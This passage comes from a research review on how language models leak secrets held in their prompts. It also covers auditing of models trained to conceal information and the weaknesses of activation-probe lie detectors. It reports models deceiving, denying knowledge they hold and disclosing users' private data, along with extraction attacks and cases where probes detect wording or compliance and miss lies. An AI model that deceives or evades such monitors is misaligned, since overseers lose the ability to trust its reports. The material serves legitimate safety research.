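The reader also needs a candidate word. Identifying one word out of 15 equally likely ones takes $\log_2 15 = 3.9$ bits, and identifying one out of a whole vocabulary takes many more. A story's avoidance of patience is little help to a reader who hasn't already considered that word. The guesser named the exact word in 2 of 210 trials under the stricter instruction, compared with 45 of 210 under the standard one. Some of those 45 successes came after several wrong guesses, so a real reader would need some way to check each guess.

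Whether the stricter instruction protects a secret therefore depends on what the reader already suspects. It would help hide the secret from a stranger who has no idea what it is, but it could make it easier for a relative who suspects diabetes to confirm it.

Comparing several outputs can also reveal that a model is avoiding its secret. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those that hid "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room, an exception that someone who knew its habit could spot.

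### Longer texts, larger models and decoys

The leak disappeared in short jokes, where accuracy ranged from 46% to 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke could not reveal which of those 11 it had been given. Jokes with a long setup leaked for some models, with accuracy of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays on a topic of the model's choice were about as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked clearly (71%). Holtzman and West suggest that the essay's rigid structure leaves less room for the secret to influence the writing.

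Larger models leaked more in both families compared. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while guessing accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter model was 84%. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. But if the small models also did the guessing, as in the main experiment, part of this rise could come from better reading rather than more leaking. Reading ability clearly affects accuracy, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time and DeepSeek did so 78% of the time.

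With 15 nouns drawn at random from a list of common English words, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% for the four main models that leaked above chance. Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised accuracy for all five main models, to 94% for DeepSeek.

The researchers also gave the model a decoy, for example by telling it to focus on "copper" instead of "violin". In Llama's stories, the guesser's accuracy fell to 51% for the real secret and was 71% for the decoy. Opus and DeepSeek showed a partial shift, and Sonnet showed none. Across 75 attempts to name the exact word, the guesser found the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both. The researchers take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time. But it could also be chance, because if the two kinds of success were unrelated, the guesser would find both in only 1.4 stories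 on average, and in no stories about one time in five.

### Secrets with no theme

Models can also leak a secret random number, even though it has no associated imagery. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a number to keep secret and asked for ordinary outputs, such as a list of random numbers. They trained a separate decoder for each model to predict the secret from those outputs. With the best combination of prompt and decoder, they recovered every two-digit secret in their test set from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable when the secret had four or more digits. Open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing about numbers, although they had worked well for secret words.

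They think the main cause is suppression, meaning the model avoids writing the number it has to protect. Suppose a model lists random two-digit numbers and never includes the secret one. After 500 numbers, the chance that any particular other number is still missing is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. On average, fewer than one of the other 99 will be missing, so the secret will stand out. Real models sometimes write the secret number, though less often than they otherwise would, and their lists are far from random in other ways, so the attack needs a trained decoder.

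Two results support this explanation. When the prompt contained several numbers, the decoder could recover only the one the instruction protected. On Opus, a long, emphatic secrecy policy raised the share of digits recovered from about 5% (no better than chance) to 64%. Gemini avoided the number almost completely whatever the wording, so emphasis made no clear difference.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, did without a trained decoder by assuming that the attacker has a copy of the model's weights. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked for ten random even numbers. The attacker inserts each possible PIN $s$ into the same prompt, $c(s)$, and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the lists it actually wrote:

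$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid c(s),\, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big).$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th list and $T_i$ its length in tokens. A single list distinguished among four PINs and no PIN 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. From about 20 lists, the attack found the exact PIN among all 10,000 possibilities in 24 of 50 cases, even though the researchers had discarded every list containing the PIN or a close variant. As with the short jokes, the leak vanished when the output had little room to vary. Accuracy fell to chance when the model was asked for numbers from 1 to 10.

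Stronger instructions reduced this leak, in contrast to Fairoze and colleagues' result on Opus. In this comparison, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 50.4% when the prompt told the model to act as if no password existed, and to 44.0% when it warned of an audit for leaks. The two studies used different models and attacks, but their instructions also asked for different things. A model acting as if there were no password has to produce ordinary output, whereas one told to guard a number closely may be encouraged to avoid it.

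Fairoze and colleagues also tested personal information. They gave Opus 4.6 random sets of 15 facts from one invented user's profile, such as health conditions, and had it carry out routine tasks. Their classifier detected 64% of the facts that were in the prompt, but also wrongly flagged 32% of those that were absent. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 2.4%, but the classifier then caught 14% of the facts in the prompt, compared with 8% for an ordinary judge looking for explicit mentions. These detections would be weak evidence for a caller trying to learn a single diagnosis.

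### Assistants that simply say it

These covert leaks take some effort to exploit, but often the assistant simply states the private information outright. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this early on with 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party, and agree that the colleague, who later joins the meeting, must not find out. When asked to write a summary for everyone and preserve privacy, GPT-4 included the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

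The failures were concentrated in certain transcripts. GPT-4 leaked at least once in ten attempts on 80% of the transcripts. If every attempt had carried the same 39% risk, that figure would have been over 99%. In a separate test with short stories, GPT-4 was wrong about who knew a secret in 4% of cases, but in 22% it revealed the secret to the wrong person at least once in ten attempts.

More recent tests give assistants and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) realistic private data, and leaks are still common:

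- In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents negotiate with one another while holding private information. Telling GPT-4 explicitly which items were private reduced the share it leaked only from 61.4% to 56.0%.
- *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) looks for sensitive conclusions that an agent can reach only by combining the results of several tools. GPT-5.4 completed 98.2% of its tasks but disclosed such a conclusion, which the task did not require, in 86.4%.
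- In *Capable but Careless* (2026), agents operate a computer containing a user's personal data. Among those that completed more than 75% of their tasks, the leak rate on tasks they did not refuse ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 leaked relatively little, mainly because it refused so often.
- *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tests whether models obey limits on how much detail to disclose. Most broke them in roughly 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the model and on which of two AI judges did the scoring.

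The rates are not comparable because the tests count different things as leaks. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives further, second-hand evidence of leaks, citing violation rates of up to 69% for frontier models on CIMemories, the test from which Fairoze and colleagues took their user profile.

Newer agents seem to recognise the most obvious secrets. *AgentCIScope* (2026) finds that they protect explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, much better than contextual information, such as personal preferences. Open and covert disclosure are also hard to separate clearly. *PDC-Bench* distinguishes semantic leaks from outright ones, and one judge found semantic leaks more common in every model listed.

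The meeting summaries provide little evidence about enrichment, because the model repeats information already in the prompt and fails to judge who should see it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* studies a case closer to the clinic's metformin problem, in which the model works out something the record does not state. But in that paper, several tool results together support each conclusion, so the model may not need any stored fact to reach it.

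### Hinting without giving the word away

In the party game The Chameleon, three of four players know which of 16 listed words is the secret. The fourth, the chameleon, knows only the list. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the others catch the chameleon, it can still win by guessing the secret. The players who know the secret therefore have to reveal enough to show that they know it, but not so much that the chameleon can guess it.

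Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play a game in which three players know a secret and a fourth, the chameleon, does not. The informed players win if they catch the chameleon by vote and it then fails to guess the secret from 16 options. If they said nothing useful and always voted for whoever spoke first, they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time and it would guess wrong 15 times out of 16, so they would win $\frac14 \times \frac{15}{16} = 23\%$ of games. Each line-up of models played 100 games. When GPT-5 played both sides, the informed players caught the chameleon in 64% of games but won none, because the chameleon then guessed the secret every time. The other five models won between 2% and 11% of games as the informed side against copies of themselves. In GPT-4.1's games, the chameleon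 could guess the secret about 85% of the time from the first informed player's word alone.

This failing differs from the one in the violin story, because the game rewards hints and the models gave hints that were too easy. Karabag and colleagues also looked for the cause inside two open models and found a direction in the middle layers that tracked how much the prompt had told the model to reveal. They then shifted the activations along it towards concealment. For Llama 3.1 70B, this lowered a caught chameleon's success rate from 86% to 48%, while instructions to be cryptic lowered it only to 68%. Each rate comes from the 21 to 44 games in which the chameleon was caught, so the differences are uncertain. The result suggests that models can conceal more than they do when asked, at least in this game.

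### Why a chatbot can't host hangman

A model hosting a game of Hangman may have no secret to leak. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, point out that ordinary chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. If the model picks its word in that reasoning, it has no record of the word on the next turn.

They prove that such a host cannot both keep its word undetermined in the conversation and answer consistently. Suppose the visible letters are "_ _ z z", which fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. If the word is "jazz", the host must fill in the first letter. If it is "fuzz", the host must say there is no J. But the reply $y_t$ depends only on the public conversation $H_{t-1}$ and the new guess $x_t$,

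$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t),$$

and these are the same in both cases. The host therefore gives each reply with the same probability whichever word it originally picked, and cannot be right for both.

The proof assumes that the word can vary from game to game. A host that always picked "jazz" could answer consistently without any memory, but anyone who had played before would know the word. The proof also assumes that the host sees nothing the player can't see.

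To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several branches. In one they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked whether it was one of five possible words. Four open models without private memory gave consistent answers in 2% to 12% of hangman games. With private notes that a fixed procedure updated each turn, Qwen3-235B was consistent in every game. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) makes a similar case about bulls-and-cows, a game of guessing a hidden number.

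Holtzman and West cite the hangman proof as a theoretical foundation for their results, but the proof does not cover those results. Their story-writing models have the secret in the system prompt, where the reader can't see it, and can attend to it at every step. Private notes solve the hangman problem by creating the same situation. The notes let a model stay consistent, but the secret in them could influence everything it writes afterwards.

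### Does enrichment put the strings in the violin story?

The prompt names the violin but not its strings or bow, so the model must have supplied those from its weights, as with the koalas and eucalyptus in the priming experiments. Early layers may have added these details at the word "violin". Holtzman and West propose that attention is the cause, because a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and the word can then influence each open choice of setting or character. The two explanations are compatible, because attention could carry the details that early layers added at "violin" into the story.

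Enrichment at the secret word cannot be the whole explanation. The standard and stricter instructions both begin "Your secret word is 'violin'" and differ only after that, so in a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at "violin" is identical in every layer under both. Yet the stories move towards the secret under one instruction and away from it under the other. Processing after the secret word must determine the direction, even if enrichment provides the associations that the model uses or avoids.

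The number experiments show that a secret can leak without enrichment, because a random PIN has no stored facts for early layers to add. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read the first digit of the PIN from Qwen3-8B's activations with 97.8% accuracy as the model began its list, but that digit came from the prompt. When they altered the activations, the largest effects on the leak came in layers 15 to 25, but these effects were rare and averaged about zero across everything they tried. Neither this experiment nor the steering in the Chameleon game tested what early layers add at the secret word.

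A direct test would be fairly simple on an open model that leaks, such as Gemma 3 12B. Researchers would give it the standard prompt, switch off the early MLPs' updates at the secret word only, and have it write the story. A separate model would guess the word, so that the intervention could not affect the guesser. If enrichment contributes to the leak, accuracy should fall from about 83% towards 50%. Under the stricter instruction, accuracy should rise towards 50%, because the model writing the story would have fewer associations to avoid.

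The main difficulty is that early MLPs may also help the model recognise the word. If switching them off made "violin" unrecognisable, the leak would disappear whether or not enrichment caused it. The researchers would need to check that the model could still repeat the word on request, and that switching off the same MLPs at a neutral word in the prompt left the leak unchanged. They would also need many more than 15 stories. With 200 independent pairs for each version, a fall from 84% to 70% would be more than three standard errors.

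Even if the leak did not fall, early enrichment might still contribute to it. Early attention adds some of the attributes in certain models, and Hochman and colleagues found other ways for later layers to recover a fact. The model could also retrieve "strings" and "bow" only once the story had reached a music shop. To test for that, the researchers could leave the prompt alone and switch off early MLPs at each word of the story as the model writes it.

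## Audits of concealing models and lie detectors

If a model loads a withheld fact whenever the fact's subject comes up, a clinic should worry about who can read the activations, but an auditor who suspects the model of hiding something may be able to find it there. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train a model to keep a secret and check whether an auditor can find it. Others build lie detectors, which are meant to show from the activations whether a model is being honest, usually without identifying what it is hiding.

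### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- The secret-word models play a guessing game. They give hints about a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never write it.
- The encoded-instruction model receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but will not reveal it.
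- The gender models give advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man). If the user asks, they reply that they cannot tell the user's gender.

The secret word never appears in the training data or the prompt, and the gender models had to infer the user's gender from sample answers on topics like iron intake. These two secrets are therefore stored facts, while the encoded instruction is an in-context secret.

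The auditor, a smaller language model, saw one exchange with the concealing model and guessed the secret, either from the text alone or with extra information from a middle layer. That information was either the logit lens's top words or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can describe many of these features in words. Cywiński and colleagues used ordinary questions, which let the model use its secret, and direct demands to reveal it. For the direct demands, they also tried text-based methods, which prompt the model in ways that make disclosure more likely.

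| Secret | Question | Text alone | With logit lens | With sparse autoencoder (best version) | Best text-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 | not tested |
| Word | Direct | 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 18.5 | 35.0 | not tested |
| Instruction | Direct | 13.4 | 21.4 | 42.5 | 96.8 |
| Gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | 68.2 | 85.4 | not tested |
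| Gender | Direct | 50.5 | 66.2 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses (chance is 50% for gender). The figures for the instruction are scores out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came to its meaning.

Reading the model's internals usually helped the auditor. The logit lens doubled the auditor's accuracy on the secret word when the model was giving hints. Accuracy fell to 19.4% when the researchers applied the lens to the original model, which had no secret, so the useful signal came from training the model on the secret. But the best tool depended on the kind of secret, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind to expect would not know which tool to trust. The logit lens did well on single words but made the auditor worse at guessing the instruction from ordinary questions. A simpler method, which compares an activation with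 the model's starting vectors for individual words, did best on the instruction and scored about 50 on both kinds of question.

The text-based methods did better still, revealing the instruction and the gender almost every time without access to the activations. Earlier the same year, the group had trained 20 secret-word models for *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Over ten responses, the logit lens placed the secret among its top five words at least once for 75% of these models. Another language model that read only the hints guessed the word at least once for 95% of them, so in this game the text already revealed most of what the activations could.

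### A refusal need not touch the secret

The logit lens added 42 points to the auditor's accuracy when the secret-word models gave hints, but only 3 when they faced a direct demand. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model needs the word to write a hint, but can recognise and refuse a demand without retrieving it. The word is therefore present in the activations in only a fraction of exchanges with a direct demand.

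Training also made the models very unlikely to write the secret word itself, and this might have hidden the word from the logit lens. But the models were just as unlikely to write the word when giving hints, and the lens found it in that case. The word could still have been present in a layer or form that none of the methods detected.

This is evidence against a strong version of the enrichment thesis, in which a model retrieves everything it has learned about a subject as soon as the subject comes up. Asking for "your secret word" apparently wasn't enough to make the model retrieve the word, even though it had learned the word thoroughly. The evidence doesn't apply directly to names. A model's training data includes a great deal about Marie Curie, and its early layers may retrieve those facts more automatically than a word learned from 300 short games. Some models also represent the secret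 internally while refusing to reveal it. With the gender models, the sparse autoencoder was as useful when users asked directly about their own gender as when they asked about something else. These models may represent the user's gender more often because it affects how they address the user in many conversations.

The training data also affected how well internal methods worked. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the published version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material, and those results weakened. A model trained only on hints about gold may represent gold even when gold is irrelevant to its task. The 20 earlier models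 were trained only on game conversations, so their logit-lens results may also be inflated. A model that learned a secret during ordinary training, among billions of other documents, would probably be harder to audit.

### Four ways to leave a fact unsaid

An auditor who finds a fact in the activations has learned what the model knows, but not whether the model is doing anything wrong by leaving it out. Take Tomas Lind again, the invented man whom a model knows to be a baker in Oslo with asthma. Suppose that four prompts begin with his name:

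| Case | The prompt after "Tomas Lind" | The model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary silence | "is expecting a parcel. Which city does he live in?" | "Oslo." |
| Authorised confidence | "has asked this office to keep his health private. Is he ill?" | "I can't discuss that." |
| Role-play | "is the hero of our comedy. His boss asks if he is ill, and he bluffs. Write his line." | "Never been ill in my life!" |
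| Lie | "needs the lowest price this insurer will offer. The insurer asks: is he ill?" | "No, he has no illnesses." |

The first two replies contain nothing false. The role-play line is false, but the user asked for fiction and isn't misled. Only the last reply is meant to make someone believe something untrue.

Because each vector depends only on the text up to its own position, the vector at "Lind" is the same in all four cases, in every layer. Call it $h$. A probe gives it the same score $s(h)$ each time, so any threshold $t$ flags either all four cases or none. If researchers repeat this with many names, using each name equally often in every case, then

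$$P(s(h) > t \mid \text{lie}) = P(s(h) > t \mid \text{silence})$$

for every $t$, and likewise for the other two cases. The probe catches lies exactly as often as it raises false alarms, and its AUROC is 0.5. More training data or a more flexible probe would make no difference. A probe like Shrivastava and Holtzman's might read "asthma" at the name very reliably, but that would be no sign of a lie.

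If the prompts differ before the name, for example because a developer has told the model to deceive insurers, the vector at the name may differ too. A detector could then work at the name, but only by picking up an effect of the earlier text, which it might do whether or not the model went on to lie.

An auditor can learn more by comparing the vector at the name with the reply. If the vector encodes asthma and the model writes "No, he has no illnesses", the reply probably contradicts the model's own information. The model is then doing more than staying silent or keeping an authorised confidence. It could still be role-playing, since a fictional character's line would contradict the vector just as much. To distinguish fiction from lying, a detector has to read positions after the two prompts diverge, such as the end of the prompt or the answer itself. The probes in the following studies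 all read activations from such positions.

### Probes trained on instructions to lie

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that separated true statements from false ones, without using labelled statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the early studies that led researchers to look for lies in the same way.

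*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) presents one of the best-known detectors. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the model processes the same true scientific fact after being told to be honest and after being told to be dishonest, and the probe is trained to distinguish the two cases from the vectors at the fact's tokens. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that such probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that they had not been trained on. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that may act on an insider tip, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information.

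*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that, in the original headline result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

For an auditor, the false alarms may matter more than the correction. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 replies the corrected probe would catch 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 7% of its flags would be right, compared with about 9% at the original 96% detection rate.

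The probe cannot be learning to distinguish truth from falsehood, because the fact is true under both instructions. It learns whatever the instruction changes, which could be an intention to deceive or just that the prompt is about dishonesty. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' own paper as evidence that such probes can respond to scenarios that involve deception rather than to deception itself.

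High scores on simple tests are weak evidence that a probe detects lying in general. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using its honest and false answers about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography. The probe then scored 1.000 on history and science, but the paper cautions that it may have learned the structure of the prompts that produced the lies. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. Its probes did no better than chance on models of the same size, reached 70% to 80% on models above 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. If small models had a general internal sign of lying, a probe should have found it in both studies, so the perfect score in *Rift* probably depends a lot on the format of the test.

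### Knowledge or wording?

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is a broader test. Al Zami and colleagues describe it as containing 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. The benchmark defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

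In the hardest dataset, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer. With Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it could not detect these lies either, because "I do not know the answer" looks the same whether or not it is true.

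Al Zami and colleagues used this dataset to find out what a detector responds to. They asked models to play a range of honest and deceptive roles, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction. One such direction came from roles that deny knowing things they know. On Llama, it mostly detected the words "I do not know", flagging 95% of the honest denials as well as 88% of the lies.

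To control for wording, the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The researchers also built what they call a knowledge direction. They gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same scripted denial. Because the denial never varies, any systematic difference in its vectors must have come from the question through attention.

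The researchers compared each direction with 1,000 random ones. The table's last column gives the score that only 2.5% of the random directions exceeded. Mistral's results come from the same reply as Llama's, while the researchers had to reconstruct comparable sets of replies for Qwen and Gemma.

| Model | Best role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions (top 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
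| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

When the wording is the same, the role-play directions lose most of their advantage over random directions, except on Mistral. The knowledge direction does better on three of the four models, though only narrowly on Qwen, and the Gemma result is based on just 34 lies.

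Of these detectors, the knowledge direction comes closest to detecting what enrichment would supply, which is whether the model has the answer. But it could also be detecting the topic, because the lies and the honest denials respond to different questions. A classifier that saw only the text could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues then used a second set of more closely matched questions, written by Claude, which lowered this figure to 86% and produced almost the same direction. This weakens the topic explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the two kinds of question can still usually be told apart by their text.

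Even a perfect test of what a model knows would not show why it withholds that knowledge. A model that says it doesn't know how to make a toxin may be protecting the public, but its activations would show the knowledge just as clearly as those of a model hiding a fault from its developer. If the first model had replied "I can't help with that", it would have withheld the information, as it was authorised to do, without saying anything false.

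### Truth, or the answer the prompt calls for?

A detector that reads the end of the prompt may pick up the answer the model is about to give, which is hard to distinguish from the truth in many experiments. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed models factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Before each statement, they gave an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive, or a neutral instruction. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% of simple statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

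A linear probe at the last token before the answer could predict the model's reply under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the activations. The honest and neutral instructions produced nearly the same features, while the deceptive instruction changed them greatly, especially around the middle layers. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the factual signal and that later layers reverse the answer.

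Predicting the reply does not establish that the reversal happens that way, though it may well. When a model obeys an instruction to answer incorrectly, its reply is the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with the sign changed. The topic of the prompt may also explain the shift in features, because the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and the last token can attend to all of them. A prompt that used the same words but asked for a correct answer would show how much of the shift the words themselves cause.

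Jayabahu separated the truth from the expected answer with a simple game. The prompt sets a flag to 0 or 1, and a self-described ally or rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The paired prompts are identical up to the word "ally" or "rival", so no detector could predict the model's answer before that word. Jayabahu's probes read the last position in the prompt.

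Let $b$ be the value of the flag and $a$ the answer the game calls for. With an ally, $a = b$. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets identical labels whether the researcher means it to learn $a$ or $b$. With a rival, $a = 1 - b$, so for any fixed probe

$$\text{AUROC}_a = 1 - \text{AUROC}_b.$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival in every test. A probe trained on allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which means it must score 0.994 for the expected answer. Another probe, trained on allies and rivals together, recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or discard what it knew. However, the prompt states the flag's value, and the second probe may have been reading a retained copy of it. The result is therefore weaker evidence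 about facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights.

Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion when they tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models. Half came from an ordinary assistant that answered correctly, and half from characters who believe falsehoods, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. At first each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers then placed both true and false answers after the same character's prompt.

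They also built a test in which obeying an instruction means being wrong. Asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, a model can give the right number in the wrong brackets, "(13)", or the wrong number in the right ones, "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranks the true answer as more truthful:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
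|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Earlier probe trained on true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Cooney and colleagues, follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

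Cooney and colleagues' probe reads the activations as the model answers a question about whether it has just lied. This probe and the one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest instructions both did well when the prompts differed and badly when they didn't. Four of the other existing probes still scored above 0.8 when both answers followed the character's prompt. On the brackets test, seven of the eight existing probes ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The eighth did the opposite, but it also ranked true and false answers the wrong way round on other tests. These probes seem to have learned to detect compliance, because the truthful answer in their training data was usually also the one the model was supposed to give.

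### How the builders reply

Lennart Bürger, one of the new probe's developers, co-wrote the stress tests and had helped develop the earlier probe for true and false statements. For the new version, the researchers added questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so that truth and compliance no longer coincided in the training data. They acknowledge that its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since they trained it on the same conflict. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because it had not trained on them. Their results also suggest that other confusions remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three tests for known confusions but still scored 0.171 on answers that followed the character's prompt.

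For this dataset, von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, even when the model is playing a part, because a user sees the same false content either way. A probe that meets this standard would flag both Lind's line in the comedy and the reply to his insurer. It would detect known falsehoods, but an auditor would still have to work out the intent behind them.

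Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, defend the idea that models have a general representation of truth. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and facts within fiction. Each probe worked well on the other kinds but failed almost entirely (AUROC about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to flatter the user or was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues argue that failures like these, which critics had taken as evidence against a general representation, may instead come from training data too narrow to find it.

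That answers whether general truth directions exist, but not whether the model uses them. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers. Pushing along the general direction made its answers slightly worse, so the model may not use the general signal even if it can be decoded.

Other researchers have tried to make probes more general by restricting the directions they can use. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds probes from the activations of models playing honest and deceptive characters, and reports that they transfer better to new datasets than ordinary probes do. Al Zami and colleagues extended this method to larger models. Their broadest role-play direction transferred better than ordinary probes on three of four models but failed on Qwen. When they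 set thresholds to falsely flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, all six detectors they checked caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

### Did the model believe otherwise?

All these tests depend on knowing which responses are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody yet has enough reliably labelled examples. Chughtai had also worked on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

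Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve an outcome by making someone believe something false. They describe three cases that can be mistaken for it. First, a model may have learned a reflex, such as giving wrong answers to any user named Alice, without trying to make her believe anything. Second, it may be playing a role. Given a scenario about a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, Gemini 2.5 Pro added descriptions of its posture and expression, as if writing a story. Third, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and they argue that it may have been sincere.

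One of their examples comes from an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset. The user claims that a correct answer would help them make a bioweapon and asks the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. The answer was false, but the explanation makes an intent to deceive the user unlikely.

Smith and colleagues argue that without clear examples of strategic deception, nobody can show that a probe works on the cases that matter most, though they don't claim that probes cannot work. Detecting known falsehoods instead makes examples easier to find, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They consider labels taken from the model's written reasoning sound for some current models, but such labels miss any deception that the model doesn't write down.

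Cooney and colleagues followed the suggestion to use written reasoning. They argue that many earlier models trained to lie may not have believed the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 new models from two Qwen models and checked that each used its hidden belief when reasoning about other tasks. For example, one model believes that the user is a woman. When she asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it reasons that she is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When she asks whether it thinks she is male or female, it reasons that it knows, then replies that it has no information about her gender. Because the model reasons that it knows the answer before denying it, the denial meets the definition of a lie much more clearly than a reflexive denial would.

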